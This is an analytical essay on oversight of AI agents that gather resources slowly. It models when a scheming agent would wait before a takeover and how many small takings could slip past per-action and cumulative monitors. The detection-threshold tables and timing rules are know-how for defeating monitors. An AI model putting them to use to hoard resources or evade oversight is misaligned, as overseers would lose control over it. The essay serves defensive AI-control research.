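# Monitoring slow resource accumulation by patient AI agents

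## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions. Today it is usually a large language model connected to software tools, and it can run code, rent servers, log in to services and pay bills. The people responsible for agents mostly watch for single actions that look dangerous. Slow accumulation, in which an agent gathers more resources than its work requires, is harder to see because each amount is too small to attract notice.

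Suppose a company has an agent that does about twenty data-preparation jobs a week for its analysts. For each job, the company supplies money, prepaid computing time and the logins the job needs. After each job, the agent keeps two dollars in a payment account, one unused hour of computing time, and one credential (a password or digital key) it could have handed back. The company's software raises an alarm when a single job leaves more than fifty dollars unexplained. The alarm would sound if the agent took two thousand dollars in one afternoon, but two dollars a job does not trigger it. After a year, the agent has about two thousand dollars, a thousand spare hours of computing time and perhaps a thousand credentials, fewer if some have expired.

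Nothing in this case proves bad intent. A merely untidy agent would leave the same residue. The worry concerns an agent with aims its overseers would reject, for which protracted accumulation (many small steps) may be a better plan than abrupt accumulation (the same total at one stroke). The proposal is that overseers should keep running totals of what an agent gathers over long periods, as well as judging each action. The argument for it is a chain of four claims:

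1. Some AI agents are patient: they give up little value by delaying, and so will wait if waiting improves their prospects.
2. Patience favours small, reversible gains over one bold seizure.
3. Running totals reveal gains that single actions hide.
4. Overseers who act on those totals end up safer than overseers who do not.

Any step in this argument can fail. A patient agent may still strike immediately if waiting can only worsen its position. Overseers may discover a hoard, and their response may push the agent into using it early. Counting an agent's resources still has some value even if no agent is patient, because anyone who breaks into the agent's account could use a thousand forgotten credentials.

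### Far-sighted agents, and agents that wait

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a highly advanced AI would be functionally immortal, so it might lose almost nothing by waiting decades. It could use that time to gather resources and trust and to embed itself in power grids, finance and supply chains, until people depended on it too heavily to resist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise a reward signal. A capable agent might plan to seize control of the signal itself. Because it would be shut down if people discovered this, it would have to hide its intentions and acquire power until it had a workable takeover plan and the means to carry it out. Both arguments concern what a very capable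 agent would have reason to do, and neither is based on an observed case.

Whether real training produces such agents depends largely on how far into the future their goals extend. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) supposes that no takeover will be feasible for at least six months. A system that cares only about reward within its current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores, has no incentive to prepare for a takeover if the episode is shorter than that. It might even inform on other AIs if doing so earned it reward within the episode. A schemer, meaning an AI that fakes good behaviour in training to get power later, is usually assumed to have much longer-term goals, and would plan for the takeover from the start. Carlsmith's earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argued that training on tasks with many sequential steps was likely to produce far-sighted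 agents by default. It allowed, however, that short-sightedness might be easier to instil, and to check for, than most other properties of an agent's objective.

The prediction that far-sighted agents will be patient assumes that they expect to become stronger or better informed, or expect oversight to loosen. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent without these expectations. The agent earns a fixed reward each period and faces a fixed chance of shutdown each period. At any time it can accept a one-time penalty to escape human control permanently, and the attempt always succeeds. If the chance of shutdown is 1% and the agent values next period's reward at 99% of today's, staying cooperative is worth about 50 periods of reward, and escaping at once is worth 99, minus the penalty. The agent therefore escapes immediately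 if the penalty is below roughly 49 periods of reward, and never escapes if it is higher. Waiting is never the best plan, because nothing in the model improves with time while the risk of shutdown continues. If an agent does expect its position to improve, how long it should wait is a separate calculation.

### Option value

Economists have studied in detail one of those reasons for delay, the prospect of better information. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and an irreversible step destroys it. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a canal that a government might dig through Everglades National Park. Digging would permanently ruin the park's ecology, but if the government waits, it can still dig later. The canal is therefore worth building only if its benefits exceed its costs by some margin. It can be right to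 wait until the benefits are twice the costs, even with figures that McDonald and Siegel call surprisingly reasonable.

The standard worked example is a factory that a firm can build for 1,600 and can never sell. The factory makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will move to 300 or to 100, with equal chance, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. These are the figures usually used in teaching; *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the same example with costs and prices half as large.

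If the firm builds now, it sells one widget at 200 and expects an average of 200 a year afterwards, an income stream worth 200 / 0.10 = 2,000 today. The investment is worth

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600.

That is a profit, and a simple rule of investing whenever the expected value is positive would tell the firm to go ahead. But suppose it waits a year and builds only if the price rises. At 300 a widget, the factory will then be worth 300 + 3,000 = 3,300, for a gain of 1,700 over its cost. At 100 a widget it would be worth only 1,100, so the firm keeps its money. The value today of waiting is

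(½ × 1,700 + ½ × 0) / 1.10 = 773.

Waiting is worth 173 more, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale. This difference is the option value, the most the firm should pay for the freedom to decide later.

Like the factory, an AI agent's bold seizure cannot be undone. Once an agent has disabled its monitor or emptied an account, its overseers know what it is, and it cannot go back to being trusted. If it is unsure whether the attempt would succeed, and expects to learn more, it has a reason to wait even when the odds already look favourable. In *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, Dixit and Pindyck (1997) list three features that together produce this reason to wait: uncertainty about the future, costs that the investor cannot recover, and a free choice of timing. Pindyck's exceptions are firms that a competitor is about to pre-empt and firms whose patent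 or lease is running out. An agent that expects its developer to replace it next month is in much the same position.

### Why reversible steps escape the reason for delay

If an investor could always recover the cost for certain, McDonald and Siegel point out, waiting would have no value. A small change to the factory example makes the point in numbers. Let the builder promise to buy the factory back after one year for the full 1,600. Now the firm can build at once, sell one widget at 200, and hand the factory back if the price falls. This plan is worth

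−1,600 + 200 + (½ × 3,300 + ½ × 1,600) / 1.10 = 827,

which beats the 773 from waiting. The firm keeps its protection against a low price and gains a year's sale, at the cost of a year's interest on its money. The refund has to be nearly complete, however: with these figures, building early wins only if the buy-back price is above 1,480, or 92.5% of the cost.

An agent's small gains are often reversible. It can release a spare server tomorrow, so it need not know today whether the server will prove useful. Reversibility removes an objection to taking the server now, but it does not give the agent a reason to acquire it. In *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) find that the option to withdraw generally raises the incentive to invest, while the option to expand later reduces it. An agent that can get a server at any time therefore has little reason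 to hold one in advance. Accumulating resources makes sense when holding them costs little and either future access is doubtful or the resources are useful in the meantime.

For an agent with something to hide, the main drawback of holding resources is the risk that somebody notices. The comparison with the factory fits less well here, because the agent can return a server but may be unable to erase the billing record. Discovery can't be undone even if the acquisition can, so the size of each step matters as much as the agent's ability to reverse it. An agent caught using an hour of idle computing time can give one of many innocent explanations and may lose only that hour.

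### Four kinds of resource

Compute is processing power, which lets an agent run longer calculations or more copies of itself. Money buys compute, services and human labour. Credentials give access to systems and data, and one that opens the right system may matter more than any sum of money. Influence is an agent's ability to affect what people believe and decide, for example when a manager starts approving its requests without reading them.

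Almost any goal might make resources attractive, for a simple mathematical reason. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent, and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of Π₁. If the old plans keep their value and the agent gives up nothing to gain the new ones, the best expected result within Π₂ is at least as good as the best within Π₁. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this result and notes its narrow scope. Real acquisition takes time, changes the agent's surroundings and may provoke a response, and any of these can make the larger holding worth less than the smaller one.

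Overseers cannot track all four resources by tracking spending alone. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives three examples of how a budget can fail. In the first, an agent with permission to spend twenty dollars on one read-only server orders and pays correctly, but the server comes with an administrator's credential. In the second, an agent with permission to run one helper program enrols four free ones under four aliases. In the third, an agent gets a refund for a purchase but keeps the credential that came with it, so its account returns to the old balance even though the agent now has more access.

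Influence is even harder to track because no provider issues a record of it. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), the relevant comparison is between users' actual beliefs and choices and those they would have had without the system's persistent influence. That comparison requires evidence from many interactions and many users, so auditing single interactions is not enough.

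### Totals, baselines and false alarms

A stock is what an agent holds or can reach at a given moment, and a flow is what it gains per period. In the opening case, the flow of money is two dollars a job and the stock after a year is two thousand dollars. Monitors must measure both against a baseline, which is the resource use expected of an agent that does only its assigned work. An agent that processes video needs far more compute than one that answers letters, so its higher use is not a sign of hoarding.

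Per-action monitoring judges each action or short period alone, while cumulative monitoring judges the running total. If the agent gains x on a job and the baseline is b, a per-action monitor raises an alarm when x − b is above some limit c. A cumulative monitor adds up x − b over all jobs so far and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit h. If the agent takes a steady excess e that is smaller than c, the per-action monitor never raises an alarm, but the cumulative one does after about h / e jobs. If e is two dollars and h is two hundred, that is a hundred jobs, or five weeks in the opening case.

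Real use varies from job to job, which makes the sum less exact. A false alarm occurs when a monitor flags an agent that has taken nothing beyond its baseline, and the false-alarm rate is how often this happens. Errors in the baseline add up just as gains do. If the company underestimates honest costs by one dollar a job, an honest agent will appear to have taken a thousand dollars by the end of the year.

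*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that contains both kinds of limit. It targets a different danger, hostile instructions that an outsider hides in a web page or file for the agent to read, but it describes the same weakness in existing defences. For example, a planted log entry might induce an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. RATION therefore checks individual calls and also counts tool calls, calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. By default, the limit for each count is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs on similar tasks, so if new work resembles the old, about one harmless run in twenty will exceed any given limit. This is tolerable because the system only holds the action and asks the agent to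 reconsider.

RATION's totals, however, cover only a single task, from the user's request to its completion. The agent in the opening case, which takes two dollars per job, would start each new job with its total reset to zero. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's similar move from judging single actions to reviewing whole runs. Monitoring accumulation over months requires totals that carry over between tasks and between copies of an agent.

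### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on the four claims is indirect and very uneven. Formal models can show when an agent would do better to wait, and statistics can show how small a steady gain a monitor can detect. Nuclear inspectors, competition authorities and fraud investigators have long dealt with people who split a large taking into small ones. Researchers have also run experiments with AI agents, and companies have published accounts of incidents. There is little direct evidence of agents deliberately gathering resources slowly and biding their time. The closest thing to a survey is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that those agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without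 human knowledge or permission) but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. This finding concerns what the agents could have started and does not show that any of them was waiting. The lack of known cases does not prove much either, because a company that keeps no totals across tasks has no record in which a patient agent would show up.

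## When waiting and gathering resources is the better plan

There is little direct evidence of AI agents waiting to act while they gather resources, so the expectation that they will is based on models of what a rational agent would do. Economists built the most developed of these models for firms choosing when to invest. The models give exact conditions under which waiting is better than acting immediately, but some of those conditions fit an AI agent badly.

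### What the investment models prove

The factory example allowed only two dates and two prices. McDonald and Siegel solve the general problem, in a field that economists call real options; Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is its standard textbook. A firm can pay a fixed cost at any time for a project whose value rises and falls by random percentages. The firm knows today's value but not tomorrow's. Its best policy is to wait until the value first reaches a certain multiple of the cost. If the value has no upward or downward trend, the multiple is m / (m − 1), where m is the solution above 1 of

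½σ²m(m − 1) = r.

Here r is the yearly interest rate, and σ² is the variance of the yearly percentage changes, a measure of how widely they scatter. If both are 0.02, then m and the multiple are both 2. Building a project worth exactly its cost would bring no profit today, but the right to build it later is worth 25 cents for each dollar of cost. Even if the project's value shrinks by 5% a year on average, that right is worth 6.3 cents. In the version published in 1986, McDonald and Siegel find the same factor of two for risk-averse investors who spread their money widely.

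The 1982 version also covers a project that may suddenly become worthless, for example because another firm brings out a better product. If the yearly chance of this is λ, the r in the formula becomes r + λ. With a 4% chance, m rises to 3 and the firm waits only until the project is worth one and a half times its cost. With a 10% chance, the multiple falls to one and a third. An agent whose developer may retire it faces the same kind of risk, so waiting is worth less to it but still has some value.

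In this model, more uncertainty means more waiting, because the firm profits from good surprises and can walk away from bad ones. This does not always hold. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) cites earlier work on cases where uncertainty makes a firm invest sooner. The paper's own model is of a developer investing in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. The project's value jumps up at breakthroughs and down at backlashes, and the size and frequency of these jumps determine how long the developer should keep investing before it launches. An AI agent's prospects probably move in jumps too, since it can gain access to a system through a new permission and lose it after a software update.

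Several assumptions behind these results fit a firm better than an AI agent. The firm knows what its project is worth on the day it decides, while an agent can only guess whether an attempt to escape control would work. The firm's opportunity also has no known expiry date, whereas an agent may have a scheduled retirement. McDonald and Siegel leave out opportunities with a known expiry date because the problem then usually has no exact solution. Finally, a firm that wants profit this year will still want it next year, but retraining could change what an agent wants, so that its earlier patience would serve a goal it didn't have when it chose to wait.

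### The waiting rule

For an agent considering a single irreversible attempt, the important quantity is the chance of success. Let p(t) be the probability that an attempt at time t succeeds. Count success as worth 1 and failure as worth nothing. The discount rate, r, measures how much less the agent values a prize that comes one period later. The hazard of waiting, h, is the chance per period that the agent loses its opportunity through detection, retraining or replacement. Seen from the start, a plan to try at time t is worth

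W(t) = p(t) × e^(−(r + h)t).

A moment's further delay raises p(t) at the rate p′(t), and it shrinks the value of the whole plan at the rate r + h. So W(t) keeps rising while

p′(t) / p(t) > r + h.

The agent waits as long as delay raises its chance of success, p(t), by a larger percentage than it lowers the value of succeeding. In Saklakov's model, escape always succeeds, so p(t) never grows and the agent escapes at once or not at all.

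Suppose, for illustration, that p(t) = 1 − e^(−0.1t) and r + h = 0.02. The agent's chance of success starts at zero and rises quickly, then gains less with each further period. The left side of the rule is 0.1 / (e^(0.1t) − 1), which falls to 0.02 when e^(0.1t) reaches 6, after about 18 periods. An attempt at that point succeeds with probability 83%, and the plan as a whole is worth 0.58 of the prize. The agent stops waiting then because the last 17 percentage points would come too slowly. Nobody has measured p(t), r or h for a real agent, and the periods could be days or years.

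Failure normally does some harm, so the agent should wait longer. If a failed attempt is as bad as a successful one is good, and losing the opportunity while waiting still counts as zero, the same agent waits about 25 periods and tries when its chance of success reaches 92%. The harm from failure also gives the agent a reason to learn before it acts. Suppose its chance is 50% today, and next period it will find out whether the true figure is 90% or 10%. Trying today is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Waiting, and then trying only if the figure is 90%, is worth ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, less a little for the delay. If failure did no harm, the agent might as well try either way, and the information would be useless.

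The rule can also mislead when prospects improve unevenly, so an agent has to compare whole plans, not just look at the next moment. If its chance of success has stuck at 30%, the rule favors trying immediately. But if the agent expects new access in ten periods to double that chance to 60%, waiting is worth 0.6 × e^(−0.2) = 0.49, compared with 0.30 for trying now.

Waiting can be the better plan even when the chance of success never improves, because the value of success may vary from day to day. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should use a cracked code, a spy or a double agent. Using such a resource risks revealing it, and a more important occasion may come later. An AI agent with a stolen credential faces much the same choice. Suppose that using the credential is worth 1 on an ordinary day and 20 on one day in ten, at random, and that each day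 of delay reduces the value by 2%. On an ordinary day, waiting for a day when it is worth 20 is worth about 17 times as much as using it immediately.

### Gathering in the meantime

So far, p(t) has grown regardless of what the agent does. The claim that patient agents gather resources also requires that gathering makes p(t) grow or benefits the agent in some other way. The theorem that extra options cannot lower an agent's best result supports this only weakly, because an option that never turns out best adds nothing.

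The theorem does not cover resource acquisition that is costly or visible. Suppose an agent's best plan is worth 100 with its present holdings and 110 with one more server. Renting the server costs 2, and if the overseers notice, they shut the agent down and it gets nothing. With a 5% chance of discovery, renting the server is worth 0.95 × 110 − 2 = 102.5, slightly better than going without. With a 10% chance it is worth 97, and the agent should not rent it. The break-even point is a little over 7%. Discovery can also hurt the agent without a shutdown, because overseers who learn that it can reach the payroll system, for example, may trust it with less of everything else.

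Whether an agent does better by taking many small amounts or one large amount depends on how the chance of discovery changes with the amount taken. Suppose an agent wants $1,000 and has a 40% chance of being discovered if it takes the money all at once. It could instead take $100 ten times.

| How the chance of discovery depends on size | Chance for each 100 dollars | Chance over all ten |
|---|---|---|
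| It grows with the square of the amount | 0.4% | 4% |
| It grows in proportion to the amount | 4% | 34% |
| It is the same for any amount | 40% | 99% |

If overseers examine large sums much more closely than small ones, the result is roughly the first pattern, and slow accumulation works very well for the agent. Random audits that ignore size produce the last pattern, where a single large theft is safer. The figures assume that each theft has an independent chance of being detected, which is correct for a monitor that keeps no record of earlier thefts.

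Some resources also produce income while the agent holds them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose income grows as they scale up a technology. Scaling risks a disaster that would end all income, and the risk stops when the scaling does. If a firm treats its rival's technology as fixed, it should keep scaling as long as the percentage growth rate of its income exceeds the rate of disaster risk. This is the waiting rule without the discount rate, which drops out because the firm collects income throughout instead of waiting for a later prize.

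Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but their algebra would also hold for an agent that uses spare compute immediately, if the only drawback to gathering more were the risk of discovery. Such an agent might hoard for a long time without being patient, so overseers could not infer from a slowly growing hoard that the agent was planning a seizure.

### The dispute over patience

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "the treacherous turn", now the usual name for the expectation that an AI will wait a long time before turning on humans. The AI behaves well while it is weak, because humans would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. In this scenario, p(t) has a long way to rise, and h stays low as long as the AI behaves well.

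Yampolskiy also argues that a more advanced AI might be more patient, since biologists and behavioural economists often treat the ability to defer gratification as a sign of intelligence. This inference from animals and people to software is weak. His appeal to immortality also settles little. Freedom from ageing may lower r and remove one source of h, but a system that never ages can still lose its chance when its developer retrains it.

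Millwood's forum essay *Can the AI afford to wait?* discusses that danger and predicts that attempts will come earlier and from weaker systems. Training might change the AI's goal by accident, or the developer might change it on purpose. The developer might also drop the model because a competitor has overtaken it or because the board has fired the chief executive. From the AI's point of view, a successor with a different goal is little better than no successor. Millwood suggests that the AI would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chance of success improves.

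Goal decay adds one more rate to the right-hand side of the waiting rule. If each period of training removes about 8% of the value the agent places on its later self's success, the total in the invented case rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The agent then waits 7 periods instead of 18 and tries with a 50% chance of failing. Millwood thinks the weakest AI able to attempt a takeover could be below human level at many mental tasks and far above it at others. Defences too weak to contain a superintelligence might stop such a system.

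The argument depends on how well an AI can protect its goal. Existing writing tends to describe gradient hacking, an AI's manipulation of its own training, as extremely difficult. If an AI can learn to protect its goal before it can win a takeover, training no longer gives it a reason to hurry. Millwood guesses that the other threats, such as a cancelled project or a failed company, carry a lower yearly risk than training. But the AI can do less about them, so they set a minimum for h. Training is also a hazard mainly until the developer freezes and releases the model, after which replacement becomes the larger worry.

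Both camps assume that seizing power would be rational at some point. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out how much that requires. The AI must be able to plan, its planning must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to its plans. It must consider plans for gaining power, and it must care about outcomes in the world far enough ahead for power to be useful. Its incentives then depend on how good its best harmless alternative is, how much it values success, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get there, how likely success is, and how bad failure would be.

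The value an AI places on cooperating, the harmless alternative, greatly affects when an attempt makes sense. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, after subtracting any distaste for the methods, and failure is worth 0. If cooperating is worth 10, an attempt makes sense when the chance of success is above 10%. If cooperating is worth 90, the chance must be above 90%, which the AI may never reach. The plain form of the waiting rule sets the value of cooperating to zero.

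Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk could ignore such trade-offs only because it assumed that takeover would be very easy. In Bostrom's example, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This plan would be much less attractive if the attempt had a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip lost.

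The same conditions apply to milder kinds of power-seeking, and a scheme of small thefts meets some of them more easily than a coup does. An agent that keeps two dollars from each job will probably succeed each time, and it loses little if it fails. Consistency is harder to achieve. Carlsmith compares an inconsistent agent to a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. A plan made of a thousand small steps may require consistency for a year, across many separate tasks and perhaps many copies of the agent, while a coup may require it only for an afternoon.

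Other critics doubt that AIs will have fixed long-term goals. One reply to Millwood calls the fixed-goal assumption extremely unlikely, and concludes that an AI would not rebel early out of fear of retraining. The same doubt counts against the treacherous turn, since an AI with no lasting goal has nothing to wait for. Carlsmith accepts that the length of AIs' horizons is a weak point in the classic argument. Developers want systems that can, say, make money over the coming year, but training for that supports a horizon of about a year, which is far short of caring about the entire future.

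An AI could also gather resources lawfully. In a discussion below Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI could win the right to sell its own labour and grow rich by trade, without spending resources on a fight or risking defeat. He adds that people live among others who don't share their values, and violent takeovers are still rare. Erich Grunewald answers that takeover need not be a single violent event, and that similar considerations did not save the Neanderthals. A running total of an agent's resources would rise whether it traded or stole, so overseers would have to look at permissions and purposes to tell which it was doing.

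### How rivals change the timing

An investor who waits may find that somebody else has taken the opportunity. The simplest way to model this is to add the chance that a rival takes it first to the hazard of waiting. In the invented case, a rival with a 3% chance per period raises the total hazard from 2% to 5%. The agent then waits 11 periods instead of 18 and tries when its chance of success is 67%. This lowers the expected value of its plan from 58% of the prize to 38%.

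Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a stronger effect in a model of two developers racing to deploy AGI. The chance that the system is safe rises with research time along the same curve as p(t) above. Suppose that it has reached one half, that deployment costs 10, that a catastrophe would cost each developer 100, and that the winner takes a prize of 60. Deploying first is worth

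½ × 60 − ½ × 100 − 10 = −30.

Coming second is worth −½ × 100 = −50, since the loser suffers the catastrophe too. Each developer would rather go first, even though both expect to lose by it. The harm from a catastrophe counts equally in both payoffs, so increasing it doesn't deter either developer from going first. With these figures, a developer prefers to go first whenever the prize exceeds 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 120.

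This result rests on the strong assumption that the rival will advance. Tan compares going first with going second, so his model excludes the case in which both hold back. He also derives the thresholds from payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves valuing the option to wait to later research. Weeds, whose earlier model Tan builds on, found that enough uncertainty can make both rivals delay. Two AI agents could be in the situation Tan models if they wanted the same prize and a failed attempt by either led overseers to tighten controls on both.

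Rivalry can prolong accumulation rather than prompt earlier action. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race between firms, the danger comes from continuing to scale, and competition can push the firms to scale further than a monopolist would. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Agents that compete for a growing stock of compute and hide it well from overseers might be just as hard for each other to observe. In this model they would hoard more, at greater risk, whereas Tan's developers would strike sooner.

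Overseers are also rivals in a sense, because they can stop an agent before it acts. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could reason themselves into war, each becoming more ready to strike because it fears that the other, also afraid, will strike first. An agent that expects a shutdown and overseers who expect a seizure could be in a similar position, so a higher risk of detection may either prevent an attempt or hasten it.

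### From rational agents to trained ones

All these models describe an agent that chooses the best plan for its goals, but training may produce something less orderly. Carlsmith notes that a language model may be able to write an excellent long-term plan even though its own behaviour doesn't come from planning. Such a system might leave unused credentials in place for years without considering p(t).

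Respondents to Millwood disagree about how much this matters. One expects the first systems capable of an attempt to vary, with some moving too early and others waiting too long. Another answers that a system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity will probably behave quite rationally. The first respondent then distinguishes reasoning about the world, which training rewards heavily, from reasoning about one's own future goals, which training may hardly affect. The waiting rule depends on this second kind of reasoning, because h includes the agent's estimate of what retraining will do to it.

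If agents do vary in this way, the earliest attempts will come mostly from impatient or overconfident ones. A developer that caught several clumsy attempts might wrongly conclude that its agents do not wait, because the patient ones had not acted yet. The developer can use the models to decide what to ask about a particular system: whether its goals outlast the current task, whether it expects its position to improve, and what it stands to lose by failing. But the developer would have to find the answers elsewhere, and an agent with something to hide would have reason to give false ones.

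## What a monitor can detect when gains are small and repeated

The cumulative monitor in the opening case raised its alarm after exactly a hundred jobs only because the cost of honest work never varied. When costs vary, the running total drifts even if an agent takes nothing, and this drift can mask a small theft. Statisticians who worked on nuclear inspections in the 1970s and 1980s calculated how large a theft it can mask.

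To check a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, mostly as a liquid, an inspector adds the plant's net receipts to its opening stock and compares the result with the stock that is actually there. The difference should be zero, but measurement errors make it vary even when nothing has been removed. Removing material, known as diversion, can be protracted or abrupt. The suspect is the plant's own operator, who is assumed to know the inspector's test and plan around it, as a capable AI agent might.

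### A year of weekly balances

Suppose overseers calculate each week how far an agent's resource use exceeds its baseline. For an honest agent, the excess follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve and is independent from week to week. It averages zero with a standard deviation of 10 units, so it is within 10 units of zero about two weeks in three. The overseers accept a 5% chance per year of flagging an honest agent.

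A monitor could test each week separately or add up the whole year and test once. Suppose the weekly errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 units. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 52 weekly tests at 5%, each test may have a false-alarm chance of only about 0.1%, which puts the weekly limit at 31 units. Over a year, the errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is 10 × √52 = 72 units, and a yearly limit of 1.645 × 72 = 119 units gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

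If the agent takes 237 units over the year in equal weekly amounts of about 4.6, the yearly sum averages 237. That is 1.645 standard deviations above the limit, so the yearly test catches the agent with 95% probability. The weekly tests have only about a 20% chance of raising at least one alarm during the year, because an extra 4.6 units raises the chance of an alarm in any one week from 0.1% to only 0.4%.

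The weekly test works better than the yearly sum when the theft is abrupt rather than gradual. If the agent takes 60 units in a single week and nothing else that year, the weekly test catches it more than 99% of the time and the yearly sum only 21% of the time.

### Why the plain sum is the best test

Avenhaus and Jaech showed in 1981 that no formula offers a better guarantee than the plain sum, even one that gives some weeks more weight. Their theorem concerns an adversary who will take a fixed total M over n periods and can divide it among them in any way. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the test that uses only the overall sum has the highest guaranteed chance of detection, meaning the chance of detection when the adversary has chosen the division that suits it best. *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) gives a full proof.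 With independent errors of equal size s, the proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose first that the overseers know the amounts m₁, …, mₙ that the adversary would take. A standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best test: compare how probable the data are with the theft and without it. For normal errors the comparison reduces to a weighted sum of the weekly figures, m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ. Its chance of detection is Φ(√(m₁² + … + mₙ²) / s − 1.645), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.
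2. The adversary therefore wants the sum of the squares to be as small as possible. For a fixed total, that happens when all the amounts equal M / n. The chance of detection is then Φ(M / (s√n) − 1.645).
3. Equal amounts mean equal weights, so the best test against even spreading is the plain sum.
4. The plain sum's chance of detection depends only on M. If the overseers use it, the adversary gains nothing by dividing the total differently. If the adversary spreads evenly, the overseers gain nothing by using another test. Neither side can improve on its choice.

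The full proof also covers errors that have different variances or depend on one another. When the errors are independent but their variances differ, the adversary does best by taking an amount in each period proportional to that period's variance. If the standard deviation of an agent's honest use is twice as large in busy weeks, the agent would take four times as much in those weeks, and the unweighted sum would still be the best test.

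Extra stocktaking therefore does not help, a result Avenhaus calls surprising. The stock at the end of March is also the stock at the start of April, so an error in measuring it makes one month's balance too high and the other's too low, and the error cancels when the balances are added. An inspector who measures the stock every month gets no better guarantee of detecting a theft over the year than one who measures it only in January and December.

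The theorem assumes that the overseers know the size of the errors and that the adversary fixes its plan in advance. It also does not cover abrupt theft at a random time, for which Avenhaus found no equally simple answer. The plain sum is still the best test among those that add up the periods with fixed weights, but simulations showed that it is not the best of all possible tests.

### The price of waiting for the sum

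The yearly sum can't be tested until the year ends. In the earlier invented case, the agent's best moment to strike came after about 18 periods, so a result after 52 would be too late. Avenhaus treats the probability of detection and its speed as separate aims that can conflict. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* likewise holds that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely. Avenhaus quotes Shea and colleagues, who wrote in 1981 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had never given timeliness the same importance as sensitivity.

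In Avenhaus's numerical examples, testing more often, with a separate test for each shorter period, lowered the probability of detecting a protracted theft. It shortened the average time to detection for the thefts that were caught, but only up to a certain number of periods.

A better compromise is to check the running total every week against a single limit. Because an honest agent now has 52 chances to cross it, the limit must rise from 119 units to about 135. An agent that takes 237 units evenly over the year will cross that limit about 94% of the time, typically around week 30. The agent's best strategy is to take everything at the end of the year, which lowers the chance of detection to about 92%. Weekly checks therefore lower the guaranteed detection rate by three percentage points. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985)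 analysed a model plant over 60 balance periods and found a similar reduction. Testing the overall sum detected a near-even theft of 500 kg of plutonium 94.5% of the time, while checking a running total after every period detected it 90.3% of the time.

Neither version of the sum is good at detecting a sudden theft of 60 units. Overseers can detect one by running the weekly tests alongside the sum and dividing the allowance for false alarms between them. If the sum and the weekly tests each get 2.5% a year, the total that the sum catches with 95% probability rises from 237 to 260 units, and the weekly tests still catch the sudden theft more than 99% of the time. Avenhaus and colleagues also recommend a pair of tests for their plant, and they warn against running every available test at once because there would be too many false alarms.

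### How much can escape as time passes

The 237-unit figure applies to one year. The table below gives the total an agent can take, in equal weekly amounts, before the chance of detection reaches 95%. In each case, the false-alarm rate is 5% over the whole period.

| Period | Plain sum | Separate weekly tests | Plain sum with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 119 | 239 | 146 |
| 52 weeks | 237 | 783 | 416 |
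| 208 weeks | 474 | 2,695 | 1,448 |

With the plain sum, the total an agent can safely take is 3.29 × s√n, which grows with the square root of time. An agent that has four times as long can take only twice as much, so its safe weekly amount falls by half. With separate tests, the total grows almost in proportion to time. The agent can still take about 13 units a week over four years, compared with 15 over one year, because each test excludes what it took earlier.

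The last column adds an error that all the weeks share, such as a scale that always reads slightly low. The overseers know that this error is typically about 2 units a week, but not its actual size or direction. Independent errors partly cancel over a year, but this one adds up to 52 × 2 = 104 units. The standard deviation of the yearly sum becomes √(72² + 104²) = 127 units, which raises the total needed for 95% detection from 237 to 416 units.

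Over long periods, nearly all of the error comes from the shared bias, and the total that can escape detection again grows in proportion to time, by about 6.6 units a week. If an agent takes 2 units a week, which is no more than the typical bias, its chance of being detected never rises above about 26%, however long the overseers keep a running total.

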